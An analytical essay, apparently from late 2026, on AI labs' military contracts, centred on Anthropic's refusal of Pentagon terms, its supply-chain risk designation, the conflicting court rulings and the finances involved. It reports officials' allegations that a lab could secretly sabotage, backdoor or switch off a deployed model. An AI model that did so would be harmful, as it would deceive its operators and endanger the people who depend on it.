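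| Eight firms agree to classified work (May 2026) | Probably losing power to refuse | The Pentagon announced "lawful operational use" and published no exceptions. |
| Tuned models come online (by September 2026) | Unclear | It depends on what the tuning removed. |

The table records no proven breach of a lab's mission. Critics care most about the charge that a lab has breached its mission, but it has the least support in the documents, partly because any proof would be classified. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that the labs have kept to their missions.

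In 2024 and early 2025 the labs changed their own rules, which they could have quickly reversed, but in 2026 they changed their obligations to a customer. OpenAI has said that it may end its contract if the government violates the terms, but that doesn't help if OpenAI comes to regret terms that the government is following.

We can't tell from the record why any of this happened. When Google dropped its list, its leaders cited competition between countries. Fortune noted that the change came weeks after the company's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, which hints at a wish for political favour. Critics would add revenue as a motive. These explanations all account equally well for the deletion and its timing. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI claims "both a practical and civic reason" for working with American institutions, and a mixture of motives is probably the best guess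 for most of the labs.

OpenAI and Google dropped their bans before anyone is known to have threatened them, which counts against the explanation that the Pentagon forced them to. OpenAI deleted its ban 17 months before it won a Pentagon contract, and Google removed its list of banned uses five months before its own award. Hegseth did not demand "any lawful use" until January 2026. Government pressure may well explain what the labs signed after that.

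## How much money is at stake

Each lab's 2025 Pentagon award has a ceiling of $200 million, which comes to $100 million a year over two years. Anthropic put its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $14 billion in February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's finance chief put its figure at more than $20 billion for 2025.

Both companies have grown a great deal since they signed. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. By the end of October 2026, its annualised revenue was $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had by then told investors that it had reached $50 billion.

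| Lab and date | Revenue a year | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025, doubled | $2.3 billion | 4.3% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion | under 0.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.1% |

When Anthropic signed the contract in mid-2025, the award could have added about 4% to its revenue, a useful amount for a young company that was losing money. By February 2026, the same award was worth less than 1% of its revenue. The money could therefore plausibly explain why Anthropic took the contract, but it was a poor reason to give in over the terms seven months later.

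Even these percentages are probably too high. Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that refers to 2025, when revenue was $4.59 billion, its government customers paid less than $46 million in total. The figure may leave out sales that reach the military through other companies, such as Palantir.

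### What the fee would pay for

A frontier lab's biggest expense is computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $100 million a day, once all the promised capacity is running. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) says Anthropic expects this in December 2026. At that rate, a full year of the Pentagon award would pay for about one day of computing from SpaceXAI, which is also one of the companies that replaced Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks.

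The New York Times put Anthropic's commitments for computing, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the next decade. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) repeats the figure but cautions that some of the agreements are conditional. Military contracts would have to be much larger to cover the shortfall in a lab's finances that Jacobin describes. To supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate, the Pentagon would have to pay about $8 billion a year, some 80 times the yearly ceiling on the 2025 award.

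That could happen if AI became as central to armies as Amodei expects. But in its prospectus, Anthropic points investors to a different source of growth, the work done by the world's "knowledge workers", which it values at about $40 trillion a year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The American defence budget is roughly $1 trillion. An executive who believed the larger figure and cared only about money would spend most of her time selling to banks and law firms.

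The fee matters more to a lab that is small or behind. A startup with $50 million in annual sales would triple its revenue by winning a Pentagon contract worth $100 million a year, which might also impress investors who doubted it could compete. So the profit explanation is weakest for the large, leading labs that get most of the attention.

### The cost of being shut out

A government can also take money away from a lab, and those sums are much larger. Anthropic has claimed that its exclusion could cost it billions of dollars in business. It made that claim as a party to a lawsuit, where claiming a large loss helps its case. It is more cautious with investors, telling them that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions".

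Since government agencies supply less than 1% of revenue, losses in the billions would have to come from private customers. Hegseth's announcement in February, read literally, would have stopped every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that enforcing it as written would have been "corporate murder". But the formal notice that followed was narrow and "won't be too disruptive", as Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. His low estimate of the damage is more believable because he considers the designation illegal and has no wish to excuse the Pentagon. Palantir, a large contractor, doesn't seem to have been deterred either. Its chief executive confirmed in March that the company would continue to use Claude, according to the newsletter post *AI, at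 a Crossroads* by edgyoptimist.

Anthropic is still exposed because it depends heavily on a few customers. Financial Express reports that its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for those months was about $33 billion, so each of the five paid $1.7 billion on average, or $2.2 billion at a yearly rate. If one of them left to stay on good terms with the Pentagon, Anthropic could lose more than 20 times what the Pentagon award was worth.

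Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic's shares and Google about 13%. Both companies, along with Microsoft, are Anthropic's investors, customers, distributors and competitors, according to disclosures that Mint cites from Bloomberg. All three also have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. They sell Claude and supply the computers it runs on, so if the government could make them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, it would have far more power over Anthropic than it has as a customer. Anthropic separately warns that cloud companies might favour their own models over Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. They already have a commercial reason to do that, and a quarrel between Anthropic and Washington could give them an excuse.

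Most of the loss might come from customers' caution rather than from a government order. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, go without its products or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A hospital chain with no defence work has no legal reason to avoid Claude, but its lawyers may still wonder what the government will do next.

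In June, the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them at the end of the month. Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. At its third-quarter sales, losing a tenth of revenue for one week would cost Anthropic about $130 million, more than one year's share of the Pentagon award. But the restrictions came from the Commerce Department rather than the Pentagon, and their timing is weak evidence that the quarrel over military use prompted them.

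Anthropic lists other ways officials could hurt it, the Greek news site Newsbeast reports in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico. They include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. Companies put almost anything that might go wrong into a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, a lab could lose a researcher to a visa refusal, and no amount of defence revenue would replace that person.

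Khlaaf argued that labs sell to the military to win favours, but there is better evidence that the government can punish labs that displease it. The public would need different protections in each case. Limiting what the government may give labs would help with favours, while a lab facing punishment needs courts that will protect it. Supplying the Pentagon has not fully protected the other labs, since the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies across the industry.

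### What refusing can earn

An early attempt to measure whether refusal pays came from a podcast episode on Podbean. It used prices from Ventuals, where people trade contracts meant to follow the value of private companies, to argue that the designation was good for Anthropic's business, at least temporarily. The traders were guessing about a private company in the middle of a news story, so their prices are better evidence of the mood that week than of sales.

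Anthropic's annualised revenue grew nearly sixfold, from $14 billion in February to $81 billion at the end of October. During the same period the company lost most of its work for the Pentagon, which said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, Fortune (2026) reports. Losing this work didn't stop Anthropic's growth, but the dispute didn't necessarily cause the growth, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without it. OpenAI accepted the work that Anthropic refused, and its annualised revenue also more than doubled after 2025.

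Both companies' results probably owe more to the quality of their products. The Paypers credits much of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company's quarterly growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, and he blames a run of less popular Claude models and a strong new model from OpenAI. If customers had chosen Anthropic mainly for its principles, disappointing models would have mattered less.

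The effect on recruitment is harder to estimate in dollars, but it may be larger than the effect on sales. A few researchers can make a big difference to a model that brings in tens of billions of dollars. If a lab's best people would resign over a targeting contract, even a manager with no moral objection might turn it down to keep them. But some engineers want to work on defence and might leave a lab that refuses to do it.

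### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, nine months after its break with the Pentagon. Buyers had to value the frontier lab while the US government still called it a supply-chain risk.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it forbids the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance", and that holding to these limits has cost it revenue. The wording on surveillance is broader than the exception Anthropic sought in February, which covered only Americans. The founders also write that they already work with the federal government and American allies in areas such as "intelligence collection". An investor would gather that Anthropic wants government customers,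 including some in national security, but will give up revenue to prohibit a few uses.

Iain Overton (2026), of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, is more troubled by what the company admits about its technology. He argues in *Anthropic's prospectus* that the document reveals the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight, with worrying implications for war. Anthropic warns that users could get around its safeguards and that staff could disable them by accident. That warning supports its refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons, but is awkward for a company that still wants to sell to intelligence agencies.

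Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates Anthropic's public purpose because the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. He says it is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If he is right, the prospectus is a poor guide to how much money Anthropic would give up for its mission, a figure that a company selling shares has good reason to keep vague.

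Anthropic left the share price blank in its filing of 26 October. Its own figures for the IPO are 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports. Press reports since the filing have valued the company at between $1.3 trillion and $2 trillion, because reporters used share prices from different moments and counted different shares. At the first day's close of $97.17, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.8 trillion including all those it may have to issue later, according to The Paypers.

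The $83 price was above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first set, so investors who knew about the dispute were evidently not very worried by it. They might have paid more without the dispute, but their doubts reportedly had other causes. Prospective buyers lowered their estimates in October after seeing the company's finances, and again in November after technology shares fell.

Companies with Pentagon contracts bought shares too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took part in a private sale worth another $26 billion. They would be unlikely to buy shares if they expected Washington to punish them for dealing with Anthropic.

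A stock market listing does increase the money at stake in a dispute with the Pentagon, however. At the offer price, press reports put Anthropic's value at around $1.5 trillion, or about $18.50 for every dollar of annualised revenue. By that crude measure, the Pentagon's $100 million a year would add $1.85 billion to the company's market value, while a blacklisting that cut revenue by $2 billion a year would reduce it by $37 billion. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, so their share of that loss would be about $3.7 billion. Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* similarly argues that the company's growth makes a compromise with the government more important. As the company grows, it has more to lose, while the contract stays the same size.

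Anthropic can afford a bad year. It held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, Mint reports, and the flotation has brought in much more. But it has committed years in advance to paying for computing, while its customers pay only for what they use. A sudden loss of customers could hurt it more than you would expect from its cash reserves.

OpenAI's accounts are harder to check, because it is expected to list in 2027 at the earliest and most of its recent figures come from executives and unnamed sources. Outsiders may not know for some time whether it has filed, because a company can first submit a draft confidentially. Anthropic did so on 1 June, almost five months before the public version, according to *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai, 2026).

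### When a lab would give way

Profit can explain military work even though the contracts are small. A lab that cares only about profit will sign a contract, however small, if refusing would earn it less. Its decision therefore depends on how the fee compares with everything else that changes when it refuses.

Suppose Tarn, the invented lab, has revenue of $14 billion a year. The army offers it $100 million a year to use its model for targeting without any limits set by Tarn. If Tarn refuses in public, it will gain $300 million a year from customers who like its stand, but the government may blacklist it. Assume that the same share of every dollar is profit, so that revenues can stand in for profits. A profit-only Tarn gives way if

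*contract + (chance of blacklisting × yearly loss if blacklisted) > revenue gained by refusing*

Without the threat of blacklisting, Tarn refuses to sign, because it would lose $300 million a year by signing and only $100 million by refusing. It signs once the expected loss from blacklisting passes $200 million a year, which is only 1.4% of its revenue.

Suppose Tarn also cares about its mission and would give up $1 billion a year to keep its model out of unrestricted targeting. With this sum added to the right-hand side, Tarn signs only if the expected loss exceeds $1.2 billion, or 8.6% of revenue.

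| Yearly loss if blacklisted | Profit-only Tarn signs if the chance is above | Tarn with a mission signs if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 50% | Never |
| $2 billion | 10% | 60% |
| $5 billion | 4% | 24% |

The fee matters little in any of these cases. If the army doubled its offer to $200 million, a profit-only Tarn facing a $2 billion loss would sign once the chance of blacklisting reached 5% instead of 10%. But seeing the government blacklist a rival might raise Tarn's estimate of that chance from 5% to 50%, and it would then sign for the original fee. The companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026 had all seen what happened to Anthropic. Some may have wanted the work anyway, but punishing one lab makes refusal look more expensive to the others.

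Anthropic's refusal is harder to explain by profit, though not impossible. The Pentagon had openly threatened the company, so a blacklisting was likely. If Anthropic put the chance at 80% and the yearly loss at $2 billion, refusing had an expected cost of $1.7 billion a year including the fee, or about 12% of its revenue in February. It would have needed that much new business to break even. Its annualised revenue rose by $67 billion over the next eight months, so the refusal would have covered its expected cost if one-fortieth of that growth came from the dispute. Nobody at Anthropic could have counted on such growth in February. The refusal looks more like a decision that gave some weight to principle than a marketing move, though a bold executive who cared only about money might have made the same bet.

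The numbers are encouraging for a lab that weighs its mission, as long as the government only offers money. Refusing the 2025 award would have cost a large lab less than 1% of its revenue as of early 2026, and a lab unwilling to give that up can't care much about what it refuses to do. But the government can make a threat as large as it likes. Even if Tarn weighs its mission, it still signs when it faces a one-in-three chance of losing $5 billion.

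Some people at a lab will say that no financial loss, however large, could justify crossing a red line. But a penalty that destroyed the lab would also end whatever good it hoped to do, so even a director who cared only about the mission might sign to keep a careful lab in existence. That argument is flawed because it would justify giving in to any government demand if the threat were severe enough.

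## Whether a lab can refuse its government

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government imposed penalties that went far beyond cancelling a contract. The judges who have since ruled accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a lab whose terms it dislikes, but they disagree about the additional penalties. The outcome will affect how much any lab risks by refusing.

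### The demand

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a version of Claude for the GenAI.mil platform. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

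Anthropic's rules for military customers had always included both limits. By January 2026, those rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance with the limits in force. The Pentagon was therefore asking for a change, rather than Anthropic imposing new conditions on a customer that had come to depend on it.

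Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei defended the two limits and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there and whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

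Lin points out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The ban

On 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In the same post he required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

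Civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute obeyed within days. The Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator announced that they were ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

The official reasons came later. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo in which he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its letter the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The order was much narrower than Hegseth's post, because contractors had to stop using the products only in their defence work.

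On the morning of 4 March, after the determination was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". His memo had warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a model controlled by a hostile company. Such a company could plant those even after signing a contract, though Michael perhaps believed that an agreement would remove the risk.

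### What the military did with Claude

There is good evidence that the military used Claude in operations, but weaker evidence about which ones. Three appeals judges wrote in an April order that the Department of War began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

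The best-known case is the January raid that captured Maduro. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic put press articles into the court record identifying the raid as the operation at the centre of the dispute. That shows the company thought the articles were relevant, but neither side has publicly described what Claude did in the raid.

Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in the operation, and his memo cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or ethics. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it. A supplier has to ask how customers use its product to know whether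 it works, so a lab that stops asking for fear of being distrusted will know less about what its models do.

CNBC and the Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the break. This did not breach the ban, which allowed for a phase-out, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a battle. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency also began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software. Freedom Bunker reports that Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". In November he said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", which leaves room for other uses.

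### Two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Lawfare explains that Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under one of them must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The statutes' definitions of a supply-chain risk look similar, but their differences decided both cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
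| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The judges upheld it 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

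Congress created the power in section 3252 after 2010, when it worried that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Section 4713 comes from a broader 2018 law. Under both sections, the secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

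Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. By then, the Pentagon had backed away from the main argument in Michael's memo. Anthropic had given the court detailed, unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Replacing the model means training a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government then argued that a new model might hide a flaw that its tests would miss, but conceded that this is true of any "black box" AI model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

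She also noted that nothing in section 3252 allows a secretary to stop contractors from doing any business with a company. That matters more to other labs than the details of the memo, because losing every customer that holds a defence contract is a far bigger threat than losing the defence work.

### Whether a built-in refusal is manipulation

The D.C. Circuit had to decide what "manipulate" means in section 4713. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this counts as manipulating how the product works. RedState quotes him as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" and calling the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. According to the National Law Review, the majority held that what matters is what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its motive.

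Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts of the same kind.

Suppose a museum excludes anyone who might "steal, maliciously damage or otherwise handle" its paintings. Katsas's approach would exclude a restorer because she handles paintings, while Henderson's would take the earlier words to show that the museum meant thieves and vandals. Katsas has some support in the text, since "extract data" doesn't mention malice either, though people who extract data from military systems usually have bad intentions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

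Henderson's reading seems to fit a law about supply-chain risks better, because a buyer can plan around a restriction the seller has announced but not around a hidden one. The majority's reading also covers a lot of ordinary business. The National Law Review suggests it could reach a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, or a developer who can push out updates.

Katsas's reasoning would apply to the other frontier labs too, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but says it keeps control of its own safeguards, which by that reasoning also manipulate the model. A secretary would still have to find the risk serious enough to justify exclusion. But the majority accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would do, on the grounds that he could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to checking each system that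 used Claude. A lab that has signed the Pentagon's terms is therefore safe from exclusion mainly because the Pentagon is content with it.

The two courts also described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin found that the usage rules for military customers were "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude. A lab might decide to write its limits into the contract and keep them out of the model, but then it would depend on the customer to obey them. Even that might not protect the lab. Henderson warned that the ruling would let the government designate any contractor that enforced contract terms the government disliked.

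### Speech or contract terms

Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. Part of the evidence of retaliation is what officials wrote. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo among the reasons the risk had grown. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

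The D.C. Circuit looked at much the same events and found no link between Anthropic's advocacy and the ban. The majority attributed the ban to Anthropic's refusal to agree to contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) suggests. Amodei had argued for limits on AI for years without reprisal, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after he published more of these arguments.

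The timing supports the majority. Hegseth set his deadline on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied the penalty to one contract term. Lin answers that newspapers had already reported the dispute by then, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk before they did. But refusing the term explains only why the Pentagon stopped buying, not why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors from any dealings with the company. The refusal probably caused the break, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

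In a later filing, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. This suggests that a lab can't count on being left alone once it gives in. Lin went further and took the argument as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the ban by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, but an argument that lawyers made months later is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done that afternoon.

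Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticises her ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, which leaves a lab free to refuse the Pentagon altogether. He objects to labs that want to supply the military while keeping some control, as Anthropic did.

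### Where the cases stand

Lin had already blocked the government's measures in a preliminary order of 26 March, which restored the situation that existed before the announcements. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* cites reports that the administration complied and let government staff and contractors keep using Claude, and presents this as further proof that nobody feared sabotage. But compliance with a court order is poor evidence of what officials believed.

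On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Henderson joined that order, so her later dissent was not certain in advance.

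The two designations are separate, so Anthropic's victory in August did not end its exclusion from defence work. The September ruling left that exclusion in place. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision as well.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

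A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they consider the designation a pretext, since Hegseth announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. They also point out that no other appeals court can revisit the question, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority over such cases. If they are right, the ruling governs every defence contractor in the country.

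The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists about 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic in April, from groups including 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Those employees took Anthropic's side while their own companies, its rivals, were doing business with the Pentagon. The docket lists one brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer. The number of briefs on each side is no guide to the law, as September's ruling showed.

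*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Thayer's institute also opposed a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. Such warnings give the state a reason to want control over the technology, but they also support the lab's wish to limit what the technology does.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government filed its opposition to rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That claim is surprising, because the ruling could apply to almost any software supplier. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it. He notes that in three major cases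 since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and the court could rehear the case without overturning the ruling.

### Forcing a lab to supply

Excluding a lab punishes it but doesn't force it to drop its limits. The Defense Production Act could go further. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. Hegseth almost certainly threatened to use it, since the government did not dispute Heck's account of the meeting, but he chose the designation instead.

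Hegseth's idea was unusual because it would have made a company change its product, rather than just fill the army's order first. If a limit exists only in a contract, a government could order the lab to supply the model and ignore the clause. If the limit was trained into the model, somebody has to train a new model without it. The government would then need the lab's engineers to do that work well, even though they may find it abhorrent. No court ruled on whether the Act allows any of this, because Hegseth never tried it.

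Hegseth claimed a milder power to compel when he announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump backed this by threatening civil and criminal consequences. Neither man named a law that required the company to continue. Nobody had to test whether the government could force it to, because Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

For a lab that cares about its public mission, being forced to supply a government with an unrestricted model would be worse than being excluded, because the model would be used for things the lab had refused, while an excluded lab can still decide what its model is for. But it would be unfair to accuse a lab that was forced of giving up its mission willingly.

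### Whether profit is still the lever

The main pressure on Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use came from the government, which could have made the same demand of a lab with no interest in profit. Critics of military contracts worry mainly that money will draw labs towards military work, but Anthropic was already doing that work and wanted to continue.

Still, the critics can point out that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the contract talks, though it kept two when Hegseth threatened it. Lin does not date each concession, but the record contains no mention of a supply-chain designation until the talks had become public. Anthropic probably gave up some of the restrictions in ordinary bargaining with a customer, without being threatened. Those may have been the ones it cared about least, but giving them up still fits the pattern the critics predicted.

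The state's punishment also put pressure on Anthropic largely through its business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm, and some investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons.

To see how much of this depends on profit, suppose Tarn, the invented lab, is either a company with investors or a charity that is funded by donations and gives its model away. Either way, it rents computers from large cloud companies that also work for the army.

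| What the government does | Effect on Tarn as a company | Effect on Tarn as a charity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels its own contract | Loses a small fee | Loses nothing, because it charges nothing |
| Bars contractors from using the model in defence work | Loses some sales, and nervous customers may leave too | Loses some users but no income |
| Bars contractors from any dealings with Tarn | Loses many customers and its rented computers | Loses its rented computers |
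| Orders Tarn to supply the model without limits | Has to comply or fight in court | Has to comply or fight in court |

Profit makes a clear difference in the first two rows. The formal designation of Anthropic belongs in the second row, so a charity would have found it much easier to bear. Hegseth's post belongs in the third row, where the lab is vulnerable because it needs computing power. A charity that trains frontier models also needs it, and might have less money to fight the government in court.

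Commercial control therefore makes a lab more vulnerable to pressure, including from the state. Labs have other weaknesses too, and one that gives in to such a threat may be trying to keep its computers rather than protect its profits. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the lab stood to lose and whether it could have kept operating without it.

Lin thought the government had set out to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. That fear may have influenced the companies that signed in May, but it explains less about xAI and OpenAI, which reached their classified deals before any formal designation.

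## Whether a lab's ownership and staff can hold it to its mission

The two best-known refusals of military work came from people inside the labs. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its staff protested, and Anthropic's chief executive rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. As far as outsiders know, neither decision came from a foundation, a trust or a shareholder's lawsuit, the mechanisms that are supposed to protect a lab's public mission.

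| Who could block a military contract | By what power | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of a PBC | Suing directors who fail to balance interests | No known case |
| The OpenAI Foundation | Replacing OpenAI's directors, or halting a model's release through its safety committee | No known case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replacing a majority of the directors | No known case |
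| Anthropic's founders | Running the company, and since the flotation 50.1% of general votes | Yes. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. |
| Google's founders | Outvoting all the other shareholders | No known case |
| Staff | Refusing the work, resigning or going public | Yes. Google gave up Project Maven. |

### What a shareholder can sue over

Anthropic acknowledges that public benefit corporation law lets directors balance profit against the public interest but doesn't make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". People harmed by a lab's military work, such as a family whose house was destroyed by a drone, can't sue the lab's directors for neglecting the public interest.

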